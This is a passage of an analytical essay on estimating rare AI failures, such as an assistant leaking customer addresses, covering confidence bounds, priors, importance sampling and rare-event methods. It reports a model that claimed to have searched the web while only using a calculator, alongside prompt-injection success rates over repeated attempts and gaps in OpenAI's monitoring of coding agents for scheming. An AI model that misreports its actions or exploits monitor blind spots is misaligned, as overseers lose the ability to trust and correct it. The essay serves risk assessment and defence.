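The priors in the top two rows are both meant to represent ignorance, but they give very different results. Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analysis based on either one can't be called objective when no events have occurred. They also point out that such priors are unrealistic because half their weight is on rates above 50%, and nobody would have launched an assistant that might leak in most of its conversations.

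A small change to the uniform prior can change the forecast greatly. Suppose the company had allowed a 1% chance that the assistant cannot leak at all, and spread the other 99% evenly over all rates. After the clean quarter, the chance of a leak next quarter would be about one in 60,000 instead of one in two. This is because the uniform prior gives very little probability to rates low enough to make a clean quarter likely, so "it cannot leak" becomes by far the better explanation, even though it started at 1%. The company should therefore use the one-in-two figure only as a warning that a clean quarter is no guarantee, and base any forecast on a prior it can defend.

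A defensible prior can greatly change what people conclude from a small sample with no incidents. Winkler and colleagues use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about contrast agents, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, so this sample is too small to rule out that the new agent is much more dangerous. Winkler and colleagues then tried a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below five times that level. With this prior, the upper bound after the same 167 patients was 0.11%. The bound fell because the prior assumed that the new agent resembled the old one, and a company that replaces its AI model would need some reason to assume the same about the new model.

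### Using the bound in other calculations

An upper bound is deliberately pessimistic and can mislead when used in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives in an experimental screening programme. To work out the chance that she had the disorder, they needed the test's false-positive rate, but the test had never produced a false positive.

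The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, so at that upper limit the chance that she had it was about 2%. Using experts' knowledge of the test as a prior lowered the estimated false-positive rate to one in 14,000 and raised the chance to about 5%, so the supposedly cautious upper limit had made the disorder look less likely.

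The customer-service company would face the same problem with an alarm that has not gone off all year. If it assumes a high false-alarm rate to be cautious, it will dismiss the first alarm too readily. It should use the upper bound to decide whether a clean sample meets a limit, and its best estimate of the false-alarm rate to decide whether an alarm is real.

### Planes, cars and the limits of testing

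Engineers reached similar conclusions about safety-critical software long before chatbots were in use. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a very low failure rate. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. A tester would wait about 1,141,550 years for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the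 rate.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the argument to self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, human drivers' crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries and ordinary crashes are common enough that a few million miles without one could show that the cars do no worse on those measures. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test based on deaths would need about 5 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of detecting the difference. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many of them are on the road.

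A chat assistant handles cases much faster than a car covers miles. The company gets 3,000,000 conversations a quarter from normal use, but it lacks a reliable way to judge them. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes the same problem in ordinary software, where cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible and the main doubt had become whether the test equipment could be trusted to recognise a wrong answer. That doubt also applies when a company has a model grade every conversation. If the grader never recognises a house number spelled out in words, grading 3,000,000 conversations will reveal no more of those leaks than grading 6,000.

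Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper analysed test data from a command and control system whose engineers fixed a fault after each failure. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. The most frequent faults appear early, so later fixes remove faults that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a company that repairs a leak can't assume that the incident-free record from before the repair still applies.

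Two filters that each miss one leak in 1,000 will together miss only one in a million if they fail independently, but otherwise the two rates can't simply be multiplied. Butler and Finelli considered a system that runs once a second, in which three separately written programs vote on each answer and each program fails once in a million runs. The system's chance of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 if they don't. Testing for independence at that level would require as much running as testing the whole system, so combining safeguards doesn't reduce the testing needed. Experiments with separately written programs have found that they do fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for every program, just as two filters that look for digits would both miss "forty-two Mill Lane".

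### Evidence about the design

There can be reasons to trust a system besides testing. Littlewood and Strigini's formulas include prior belief, and in principle a strong enough prior makes up for a short test. In a 1993 example, they ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that supports this conclusion gives the program a 46% chance of lasting that long before any testing. The 1,000 hours add almost nothing, so the conclusion depends on whether the prior is justified.

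A company's record with similar products can only partly justify confidence in a new one. Suppose a development team's last ten products all met their reliability targets. Starting from a uniform prior, the chance that the next one will too is 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. The new product may also differ from the old ones in ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that a good record and a test with no failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but don't think the gain is dramatic.

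Evidence about the particular design can justify more confidence. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues that developers should produce direct evidence that their software is dependable. For the assistant, the company could change the order database so that it returns only records belonging to the logged-in customer. The model would then get nothing back if it requested another customer's order, however many times it tried. Engineers could check this by reading and testing a small piece of conventional software with a clear specification, which is far easier than predicting what a language model will write. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of separation, in which a small, simple part of the system handles the safety-critical job.

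This would be much better evidence against leaks from the order database than another 6,000 clean conversations. But the rule might contain a mistake, and a proof about a design applies to a description of the system that may leave something out, such as two customers sharing a login. The evidence also covers only one route for leaks. The assistant could still reveal a stranger's address that a staff member had pasted into its standing instructions, and there is no comparable argument about what the model itself will say.

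In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini said that evidence about good development practice mainly supports the "probability of perfection", the chance that a system has no fault of the relevant kind at all. This differs from a low failure rate, and the calculation with the 1% chance showed how much it can affect the result. The level of reliability that anyone can establish depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, and Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

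If the evidence still falls short, the company can reduce what it needs to prove. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidelines that don't let anyone assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needs other protection as well. The company could similarly mask all but the last few characters of every address the assistant handles, so that each leak would do less harm even though leaks would be no less frequent.

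### Events that never reach the record

So far the trouble has been that reviewers read too few conversations. A larger sample doesn't help with events that nobody recorded.

Missing logs are the simplest case. If a fault erased one day's 33,000 conversations, the bound of 0.05% applies only to the remaining conversations. The missing day may well have been worse than average, because whatever broke the logging could also have broken the filter. If the assistant leaked in 5% of that day's conversations, there would be 1,650 leaks, more than the upper bound of 1,500 that the clean sample gives for the whole quarter. The reviewers should list the day as unexamined and look for other evidence of what happened, such as the order database's access records.

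Deliberate exclusions, such as the temporary chats missing from Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT rates, have the same effect. A customer-service company might leave out conversations that customers asked it to delete, and a customer who has just seen a stranger's address may be especially likely to ask for a deletion. The company can't extend a rate of zero among the remaining conversations to the excluded ones without some evidence that the two groups are alike.

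Monitors also miss some incidents. One way to estimate how many is to compare two independent sources, as biologists do when they count fish by catching, marking and recatching them. Suppose customer complaints uncover 40 leaks and an automatic check uncovers 60, with 20 on both lists. The check found half of the leaks that customers reported, so if it finds half of all leaks, the total is about 120. The two lists contain 80 different leaks, which leaves about 40 that nobody found. If some leaks are more obvious than others, both sources will tend to find the obvious ones, and the true total will be higher. The method gives no estimate when both lists are empty.

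### OpenAI's count for its internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published one of the largest records of AI agents doing real work with few serious incidents. Over five months, it monitored tens of millions of trajectories from coding agents that its own staff used, according to Tarre (2026), *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, an article on the technology news site IT Brief. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the agents. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

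For an illustrative 20,000,000 trajectories, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15 highest-level alerts per million, or three in the whole five months. This very low bound applies only to alerts. A bound on serious misbehaviour requires dividing by the share of such cases that the monitor catches, which gives six cases if the share is 50% and 30 if it is 10%. According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real use, so nobody can complete the calculation.

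The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but how reassuring this is depends on how many they reported. If they reported five, the true share the monitor catches could still be as low as 55%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. If they reported 20, it could be as low as 86%. Employees also probably report the cases that are easiest to notice.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic was unmonitored, mainly in custom or local set-ups. In this illustration, that could be nearly 20,000 trajectories. If one in 1,000 of them involved serious misbehaviour, there would be about 20 cases, several times the upper limit of three that the rule of three gives for the monitored trajectories. When a record this large has no recorded incidents, a small gap in coverage can add more uncertainty than chance does.

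The moderate alerts don't give a rate of misbehaviour either, because deliberate tests make the number too high and missed cases make it too low. The count also covers only standard internal use of coding agents up to March 2026. It excludes incidents in training runs, safety tests and customers' accounts, as well as anything the same internal agents did from April onwards. Later incidents of those kinds would not contradict the count, and OpenAI's clean record gave little information about how likely they were.

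### Incidents that come to light later

A report can also include every incident the company knows about when it signs and still prove wrong a month later. A routing fault arose in Anthropic's deployment on 5 August 2025, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. An incident report for the first half of August, signed on the 16th, would have listed nothing, although the fault had been misrouting requests for eleven days.

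The company can estimate such delays from experience. Suppose it looks back over several years and finds that, in a typical quarter, it had discovered only a third of the incidents by the day it signed the quarterly report. If three incidents occurred this quarter, and each has a one-in-three chance of being known by then, the chance that the company knows of none is (2/3)³, or about 30%. With seven incidents, the chance is still about 6%. So a quarter with no known incidents is compatible, at roughly 95% confidence, with as many as seven. The calculation assumes that incidents are discovered independently, which may not be true if one security team is slow to notice all of them, and it leaves out incidents that are never discovered.

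If two thirds of incidents come to light within three months of the end of the quarter, a company that checks again then and still finds none can reduce the number that could plausibly have occurred from seven to two. But managers can't wait three months to decide whether to keep the assistant running. The company could sign the first report promptly and revise that quarter's count in each later report, as statistical offices revise their first estimates of economic growth.

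To do this, the company has to record when each incident began as well as when it was discovered. If a leak began in May but was discovered in August, and the company records it only under August, the spring quarter's record will never show it and the summer quarter will look worse than it was. The dates also show how long incidents usually go undetected, which the company needs to know when it next assesses a period with no recorded incidents.

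A long clean record doesn't remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which ran complex software and reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

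## Why do the observed events not describe everything the system could output?

Even with a complete and correctly graded record of all 3,000,000 conversations from the quarter, the company wouldn't know what else the assistant could have done.

The assistant's language model defines a probability for every possible reply to every possible message, which can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens. The log holds only one reply to each message that a customer sent. The probabilities also depend on the standing instructions, tools and order data at the time. A quarter's log is therefore a small sample of a very large number of possible exchanges, and its contents depend on who used the assistant and how the company had set it up.

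A little notation helps here. Treat each conversation as one message and one reply. Let q(x, s) be the chance that message x gets a leaking reply when the system is in state s, and let D(x) be the share of the quarter's messages that were x. If the state stayed the same all quarter, the underlying leak rate was:

r = Σ D(x) × q(x, s)

The reviewers use their sample to estimate r. The sample contains very little information about q for any single message, and no direct evidence about messages nobody sent or states that never arose.

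### Other replies to the same message

Two assistants could both leak in 0.1% of conversations for different reasons. One has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in any conversation, regardless of what the customer writes. The other leaks every time a customer mentions a gift order, which one customer in 1,000 does, and never otherwise. Their quarterly records would contain about the same number of leaks, but an engineer could repair the gift-order fault in an afternoon, and anyone who discovered it could exploit it at will.

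If the reviewers found six leaks, they could tell the two cases apart by sending each of those six messages 100 more times with the same order data. The assistant with the gift-order fault would leak all 600 times, and the other would probably leak once or not at all.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeated messages on a much larger scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful requests from a public test set, such as a request for help writing a deceptive email, and sent them to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. They added no tricks to get round that training. Each model answered every request once, then another 10,000 times. A grading model scored every reply from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

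| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply, and the share of replies that were harmful could be far smaller. A request that draws a harmful reply one time in 10,000 has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 tries, but a tester who tried it once would almost certainly see a refusal. Sampling only one reply per request also made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when they were not.

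The two columns differ in sampling method as well as in the number of replies. For the single reply, the model always chose its most likely token, while the 10,000 replies were sampled randomly at temperature 1.0, so some of the increase may come from the change in method. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, had already found that tests using only the most likely output wrongly indicated that alignment had succeeded. Testing only that output is also less realistic, because most products sample their replies with some randomness.

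The grader could also have inflated the right-hand column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if the model had refused every time. Olmo's result makes this less of a worry, since false alarms at that rate would have put Olmo near 63% as well. But a grader can make more mistakes on one model's style than another's, and Angell and colleagues list grader errors among their limitations.

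The experiment does not give a failure rate for a larger commercial system, because the models were small, had no filter around them, did no extended reasoning and answered a single message. A bigger model with better training might have failure probabilities thousands of times lower, and the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B suggests that training matters a great deal even at similar sizes. The experiment also does not describe ordinary traffic, because every request was harmful by design. Angell and colleagues say that a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing a flattering or invented answer, and they used deliberately leading questions to measure those failures.

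*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) supports the narrower claim that one reply to a request is a poor guide to the others. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. The decision to refuse, help partly or comply changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. It still changed for 5% to 12% at temperature zero, which Larsen attributes to tiny numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistent grading. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm counted as unstable. Much of the variation therefore occurred where the rule itself is unclear.

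Larsen recommends ten replies per request when a test mixes temperatures. That is usually enough to find the model's normal decision, but a security reviewer is looking for abnormal ones. If a leak occurs once in 1,000 tries, ten replies will miss it 99% of the time.

Rare replies occur after innocent messages too. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, took 20 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and had a very small model answer each one 50 million times. They searched the replies for seven kinds of unwanted text, including profanity and stray Chinese characters. Of the 140 combinations of prompt and unwanted text, 108 occurred at least 500 times, with probabilities from about one in ten down to one in 100,000. The other 32 were rarer or never occurred. The study shows directly how wide the spread of probabilities can be for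 a fixed prompt, although a profane word in a 50-token reply from a tiny model is very different from a data leak.

The spread of possible replies matters to the company because customers often send the same message. Suppose customers ask a particular question 300 times a quarter and the assistant leaks in one reply in 10,000. The chance that all 300 recorded replies are clean is 97%. If a delivery strike then prompts 30,000 customers to ask the same question, the chance of at least one leak is 95%, although the assistant has not changed.

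### Messages nobody sent

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, and a model often handles similar messages in similar ways, so the company doesn't need to see each one. How far the company can generalise from the messages it has seen depends on how much a small change of wording alters the risk.

Angell and colleagues tested this by having another model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests. They used a statistical method for rare events to estimate the chance of a harmful reply to every version. Rewording often changed the chance by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. That overstates the typical effect, and the requests were harmful to begin with. Still, reviewers who have read 40 clean conversations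 about a topic should be cautious about predicting how the system will reply to the next customer who raises it in different words.

New subjects are harder to anticipate than new wording. If the company recalls a product in November, thousands of customers will ask things that nobody asked in July. Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which replays old ChatGPT conversations with a new model. It can find a failure only if one of those conversations provokes it. They give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million would have about a 10% chance of including it.

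The company can write test messages to cover what customers didn't send, but test messages have their own bias. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts from several standard tests and from real use, and asked it which were tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, depending on the group, and 5.38% of the real conversations. Judging by its reasoning, it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Conversations built from real ones looked much more like ordinary use. A set of exam-style questions therefore adds messages of a kind that customers seldom send, and leaves untested much of what they might send next quarter.

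### Messages an attacker chooses

In the formula for r, each message counts in proportion to how often customers send it. An attacker doesn't choose messages that way. He looks for an x with a high q, and if one works he can send it again. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts with the same message is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

A system can have a leak rate of one in a million in ordinary use and still leak every time it receives a particular message, provided customers almost never send that message. A low rate in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that the system resists attack.

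In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Published tests show how much repeated attempts raise the chance that such an attack succeeds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. The last column below is a calculation of what would have happened if every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed.

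| Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Success rose more than thirteenfold between one attempt and 100, but much less than the formula predicts. The likely reason is that q varies between cases, so attacks succeed quickly in some and keep failing almost indefinitely in others. An assessor therefore can't work out the risk from persistent attackers by measuring one attempt and applying the formula. In its experiments on AI agent hijacking, NIST found that counting several attempts may give more realistic results.

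Newer models have done much better. According to figures in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

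Opus 5's results are an improvement, and they weaken any claim that a determined attacker always gets through, but they don't put an upper bound on the success rate of future attacks. The rule of three would put that rate below 2.3% only if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, and nobody can sample attacks that haven't been invented yet. NIST also warns that testers can find other weaknesses in systems that withstand the known attacks.

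The quarterly sample is also unlikely to contain many attacks. Suppose three people attack the customer-service assistant during the quarter and hold 50 conversations each. The reviewers read one conversation in 500, so there is a 74% chance that they read none of those 150. If one attacker finds something that works and tells others, the number of attacks next quarter could grow a hundredfold. Attackers may also take more interest once the assistant can issue refunds. Past frequency is a reasonable first guess at future frequency in ordinary use, but the frequency of attacks depends on what attackers have learned and what they stand to gain.

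The company can't convert an attack success rate into a number of incidents without knowing how many people will attack and how hard they will try. A rate of 63% therefore doesn't mean that 63% of customers, or even one in a million, will see a failure.

### Tools, tasks and faults that did not arise

The state s includes everything other than the customer's message that affects the reply or its consequences. A quarter's record covers only the states that occurred, and the risk can differ greatly between states even when the model is the same.

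VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes a large difference of this kind in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The rate of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The results from the coding environment would have been a very poor guide to the model's vulnerability in the graphical interface.

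Much subtler differences between testing and live use can also matter. Starting with GPT-5.1, some of OpenAI's models used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but they measured 35.2 after release. They attribute this twentyfold error mainly to differences between the set-up that generated their test replies and the live service. Their test messages came from real users, so realistic messages alone did not make the prediction accurate.

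Faults elsewhere in the system also create new states. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead a model to misbehave. If the company's order database ran without interruption all quarter, the record contains no evidence of how the assistant behaves when a look-up fails halfway through. The assistant may say it can't find the order, or it may fill in the missing information with details from earlier in the conversation.

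A new tool can make an old output dangerous without changing its probability. Suppose the assistant tells one customer in 5,000 that it has changed their delivery address when nobody asked it to. It can't change addresses, so the 600 false messages a quarter are only a nuisance. If the company then connects the assistant to the address book, the same tendency could misdirect 600 parcels a quarter. An earlier finding that the messages were harmless, though correct for the old system, would no longer apply.

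The record is also a weaker guide to longer tasks. If no conversation in the quarter ran beyond 20 messages, the reviewers have no direct evidence about how the system behaves at the 200th. Published research offers little help, since Angell and colleagues tested single messages, and Williams and colleagues regenerated only the next reply in each conversation. In preliminary experiments, the OpenAI team found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates for ChatGPT. That is mildly reassuring for chat, but it may not apply to an agent that edits files and acts on the results for hours, because the agent changes its own circumstances as it works.

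### If almost anything is possible, is the standard empty?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that "what the system could output" is useless as a standard. A language model gives each candidate token a score z and converts the scores to probabilities with the formula:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

A language model computes the probability of each token with an exponential, which is never zero, so every text has some probability. The assistant could therefore output a customer's address, a Shakespeare sonnet or the contents of this morning's newspaper. Many products discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, which makes some texts impossible, but an enormous number of harmful texts remain possible. Testing whether a system could ever output a harmful text can't help anyone choose between systems, because every system would fail.

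A theorem appears to make matters worse. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked whether, for any output one cares to name, some input exists that produces it. They proved that for many common designs the answer is almost always yes. In one such design, each layer of the network adds its input x to a function f of a rescaled copy of x:

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

The output of the rescaling, LN, is bounded, so f(LN(x)) is bounded too, however large x becomes. For any target y, the map F(x) = y − f(LN(x)) therefore sends every point of a large enough ball to a point inside the same ball. F is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some point x in the ball satisfies F(x) = x. This means x = y − f(LN(x)), which rearranges to g(x) = x + f(LN(x)) = y. So the layer can produce any y, as can a stack of such layers.

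The result has less bearing on chat assistants than it seems to. The inputs in the proof are arbitrary lists of numbers fed directly into the network, but a customer can enter only words, which correspond to a limited set of those lists. Jiang and Haghtalab say their theorems don't directly apply to attacks made through prompts. They add that even if an input exists, finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation.

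Their paper even contains good evidence for the sceptic. They found inputs that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which could not have been in its training data. They also point out that the identity function, which returns whatever it is given, has the same property. A program that repeats what its user types can output anything, but nobody would call it a security risk for that reason, so the sceptic is right that the mere possibility of an output is not a useful standard.

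Estimating how probable a harmful output is under stated conditions, and how much harm it would do, is more useful than establishing that it is possible. If the assistant has never seen a particular 20-token address and gives each token a probability of one in 1,000, the probability that it outputs the whole address is one in 10^60. At 12 million conversations a year, the company would wait about 10^53 years to see it. A leak with a probability of one in 100,000 would happen about 30 times a quarter, so it is worth investigating and the address is not.

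With invented figures, the company could set out its own case like this:

| Condition | Conversations | Chance of failure in each | People exposed per failure | People exposed in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 3,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 300 |
| Attackers | 200 | 1 in 50 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Unseen address produced by chance | 3,000,000 | 1 in 10^60 | 1 | Practically none |

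The attackers account for most of the expected harm, but the reviewers' 6,000 conversations would probably include none of their successes. Counting people is a crude measure of harm, because revealing an address to a violent former partner is worse than revealing one to a stranger in another city.

The weakness of this reply is that the middle row rests on guesses. If attackers succeed once in 5,000 conversations instead of once in 50, the expected number of people exposed falls from 2,000 to 20, and ordinary leaks become the larger problem. The quarter's record isn't enough to determine which figure is right. A careless assessor could justify almost any conclusion by choosing convenient numbers, so each condition has to specify who is sending the messages, how many attempts they get, and which tools are connected, in enough detail for somebody else to dispute it.

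Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a deliberate search for harmful outputs can turn up examples too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. The possibility that an example is too rare to matter is a good reason to give it little weight when assessing the risk to ordinary customers, but a weaker reason when assessing the risk from attackers, who can run the same search. If a tester needed a week and a copy of the model's weights to find the message that triggers the output, few attackers could repeat the work when only the supplier holds the weights. If she needed ten minutes in the public chat window, the company should assume that others will find it too.

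## Can failures too rare for the sample be estimated?

If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, the company would probably never see it, even by reading 6,000 conversations every quarter for 20 years. Testers can learn more from each reply by sampling from a model that fails more often and correcting for the difference, or by extrapolating from near misses. They can also replay old conversations with a new model, or attack the system on purpose. All these methods rest on assumptions that the company can only partly check, and the first two usually need the model's output probabilities, which suppliers of hosted models often withhold.

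### Importance sampling

Suppose a customer asks where her parcel is, and the assistant reveals a stranger's address in one reply in 10,000. If testers send that message 500 times, there is a 95% chance that they see no leak. In importance sampling, they instead draw replies from a second model, the proposal model, which leaks far more often. They give each leaking reply a weight, which is its probability of coming from the assistant divided by its probability of coming from the proposal model. For k replies y_1 to y_k, the estimated leak rate is:

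estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(y_i) × a(y_i) / b(y_i)

Here h is 1 if the reply leaks the address and 0 if it doesn't, a is the reply's probability under the assistant, and b is its probability under the proposal model. In the table, the assistant can leak the address in only two ways, and the testers draw 500 replies from the proposal model.

| Leaking reply | Probability, assistant | Probability, proposal model | Expected number in 500 | Weight of each | Total weight |
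|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House number in digits | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 50 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| House number in words | 8 in 100,000 | 20% | 100 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. The typical chance error is about 7% of the rate. The testers would need about 1.9 million replies to match that precision by sampling the assistant itself. Pinterest's risk-weighted sampling uses the same correction but applies it to the choice of items to review.

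The example works because the proposal model produces both kinds of leak often. Suppose instead that it spells out the house number only once in 100,000 replies. Each such reply would have a weight of 8. In 99.5% of tests, none of the 500 replies would spell out the number, and the estimate would be about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the remaining tests, one reply would, and the estimate would be about 160 times the true rate. The average estimate over many tests would still be correct, but the company runs only one test and would very probably conclude that the assistant is safer than it is. If the proposal model could never spell out the number, even the average would be too low.

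The weights don't correct for the grader's mistakes either. If the assistant gives some harmless reply twice as often as the proposal model does, that reply has a weight of 2. If the grader wrongly flags it once in the 500 samples, the estimate rises by 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times the true leak rate.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the harmful requests they had also sent to five small models 10,000 times each. Their estimates generally agreed with the repeated sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The reduction was similar for leading questions designed to draw flattering or invented answers, and it was larger when such answers were rarer.

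The comparison covers only requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000. Even for these requests, the benchmark is imprecise, since ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated rate was five in a trillion, too low to check by repeated sampling.

The company can't run this test itself, because it would have to calculate the probability of every reply under both models. Angell and colleagues assume access to the model's weights, so the supplier would have to run it. The company's own filter is easier to account for, because the testers can count only the leaks that get past it. The result also applies to one message at a time. The testers could draw 500 messages from the logs and average the estimates, but the average would still leave out any dangerous message that no customer has sent yet.

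### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Researchers have also tried methods that need no proposal model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes one called adaptive multilevel splitting, which turns one very small probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose testers can score each reply by how close it comes to a leak. One reply in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on up to the sixth level, which is the leak itself:

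P(leak) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(level 6 given level 5) = 0.1⁶

The testers start with 1,000 samples, discard those below the first level and copy the rest. They then vary the copies at random, keeping them typical of samples above that level, and repeat the process at the next level. Six rounds of 1,000 samples can estimate a probability of one in a million, with a chance error of about 23% if everything works perfectly.

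Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) present a method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that samples only from the original model but periodically devotes more of the sampling to unfinished replies that seem likely to end in the failure. They report that it was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

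These methods need some sign that a reply is heading towards a failure. If the order database has merged two customers' accounts, the assistant may write an ordinary reply with the wrong address in it, and no score based on the text would rise beforehand. Xun and colleagues make a related point about agents, which either try to hack a website or don't. They excluded methods that need a continuous score from their comparison, because someone has to design such a score carefully for each behaviour.

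### Finding examples and estimating a rate

The company could order its assistant to reveal addresses and might get a leak every time. The testers would learn what a leak looks like, but not how often one happens without the order. To estimate that rate from the forced examples, they need to weight them using importance sampling, which works well only if the examples resemble those the assistant would produce by itself.

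Xun and colleagues chose 21 combinations of prompt and unwanted text whose true probabilities they had already measured, the rarest at about one in 100,000. They then tried various ways of making the same small model produce the unwanted text in at least 10% of its replies, and measured how closely the resulting replies resembled the model's natural ones.

No method gave faithful results with few model runs. Methods that don't train the model, such as changing its instructions, improved little after about 100,000 runs. Training the model on real examples kept helping, but it took about a million runs to catch up with the other methods, mainly because real examples were hard to find.

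They also used each altered model to estimate the original probability from 960 replies. Two of the better low-compute methods were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90. The most accurate result, after several million runs of training and sampling, was still off by a factor of about four. Counting the unwanted text in four million ordinary replies would have found about 40 cases of even the rarest kind, with a chance error of about 16%. An altered model is therefore worth building mainly when people want to study many examples, or when grading a reply takes far more resources than generating it.

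The number of replies needed for a good estimate is roughly:

n ≈ e^D / (share of replies that show the failure)

D measures how badly the altered model covers the natural examples, and is zero for a perfect match. If 20% of replies show the failure, the testers need about 100 replies when D is 3 and about 110,000 when D is 10. Altered models that needed more than the 960 available replies mostly gave estimates that were too low, so a poor altered model is likely to make the company overconfident.

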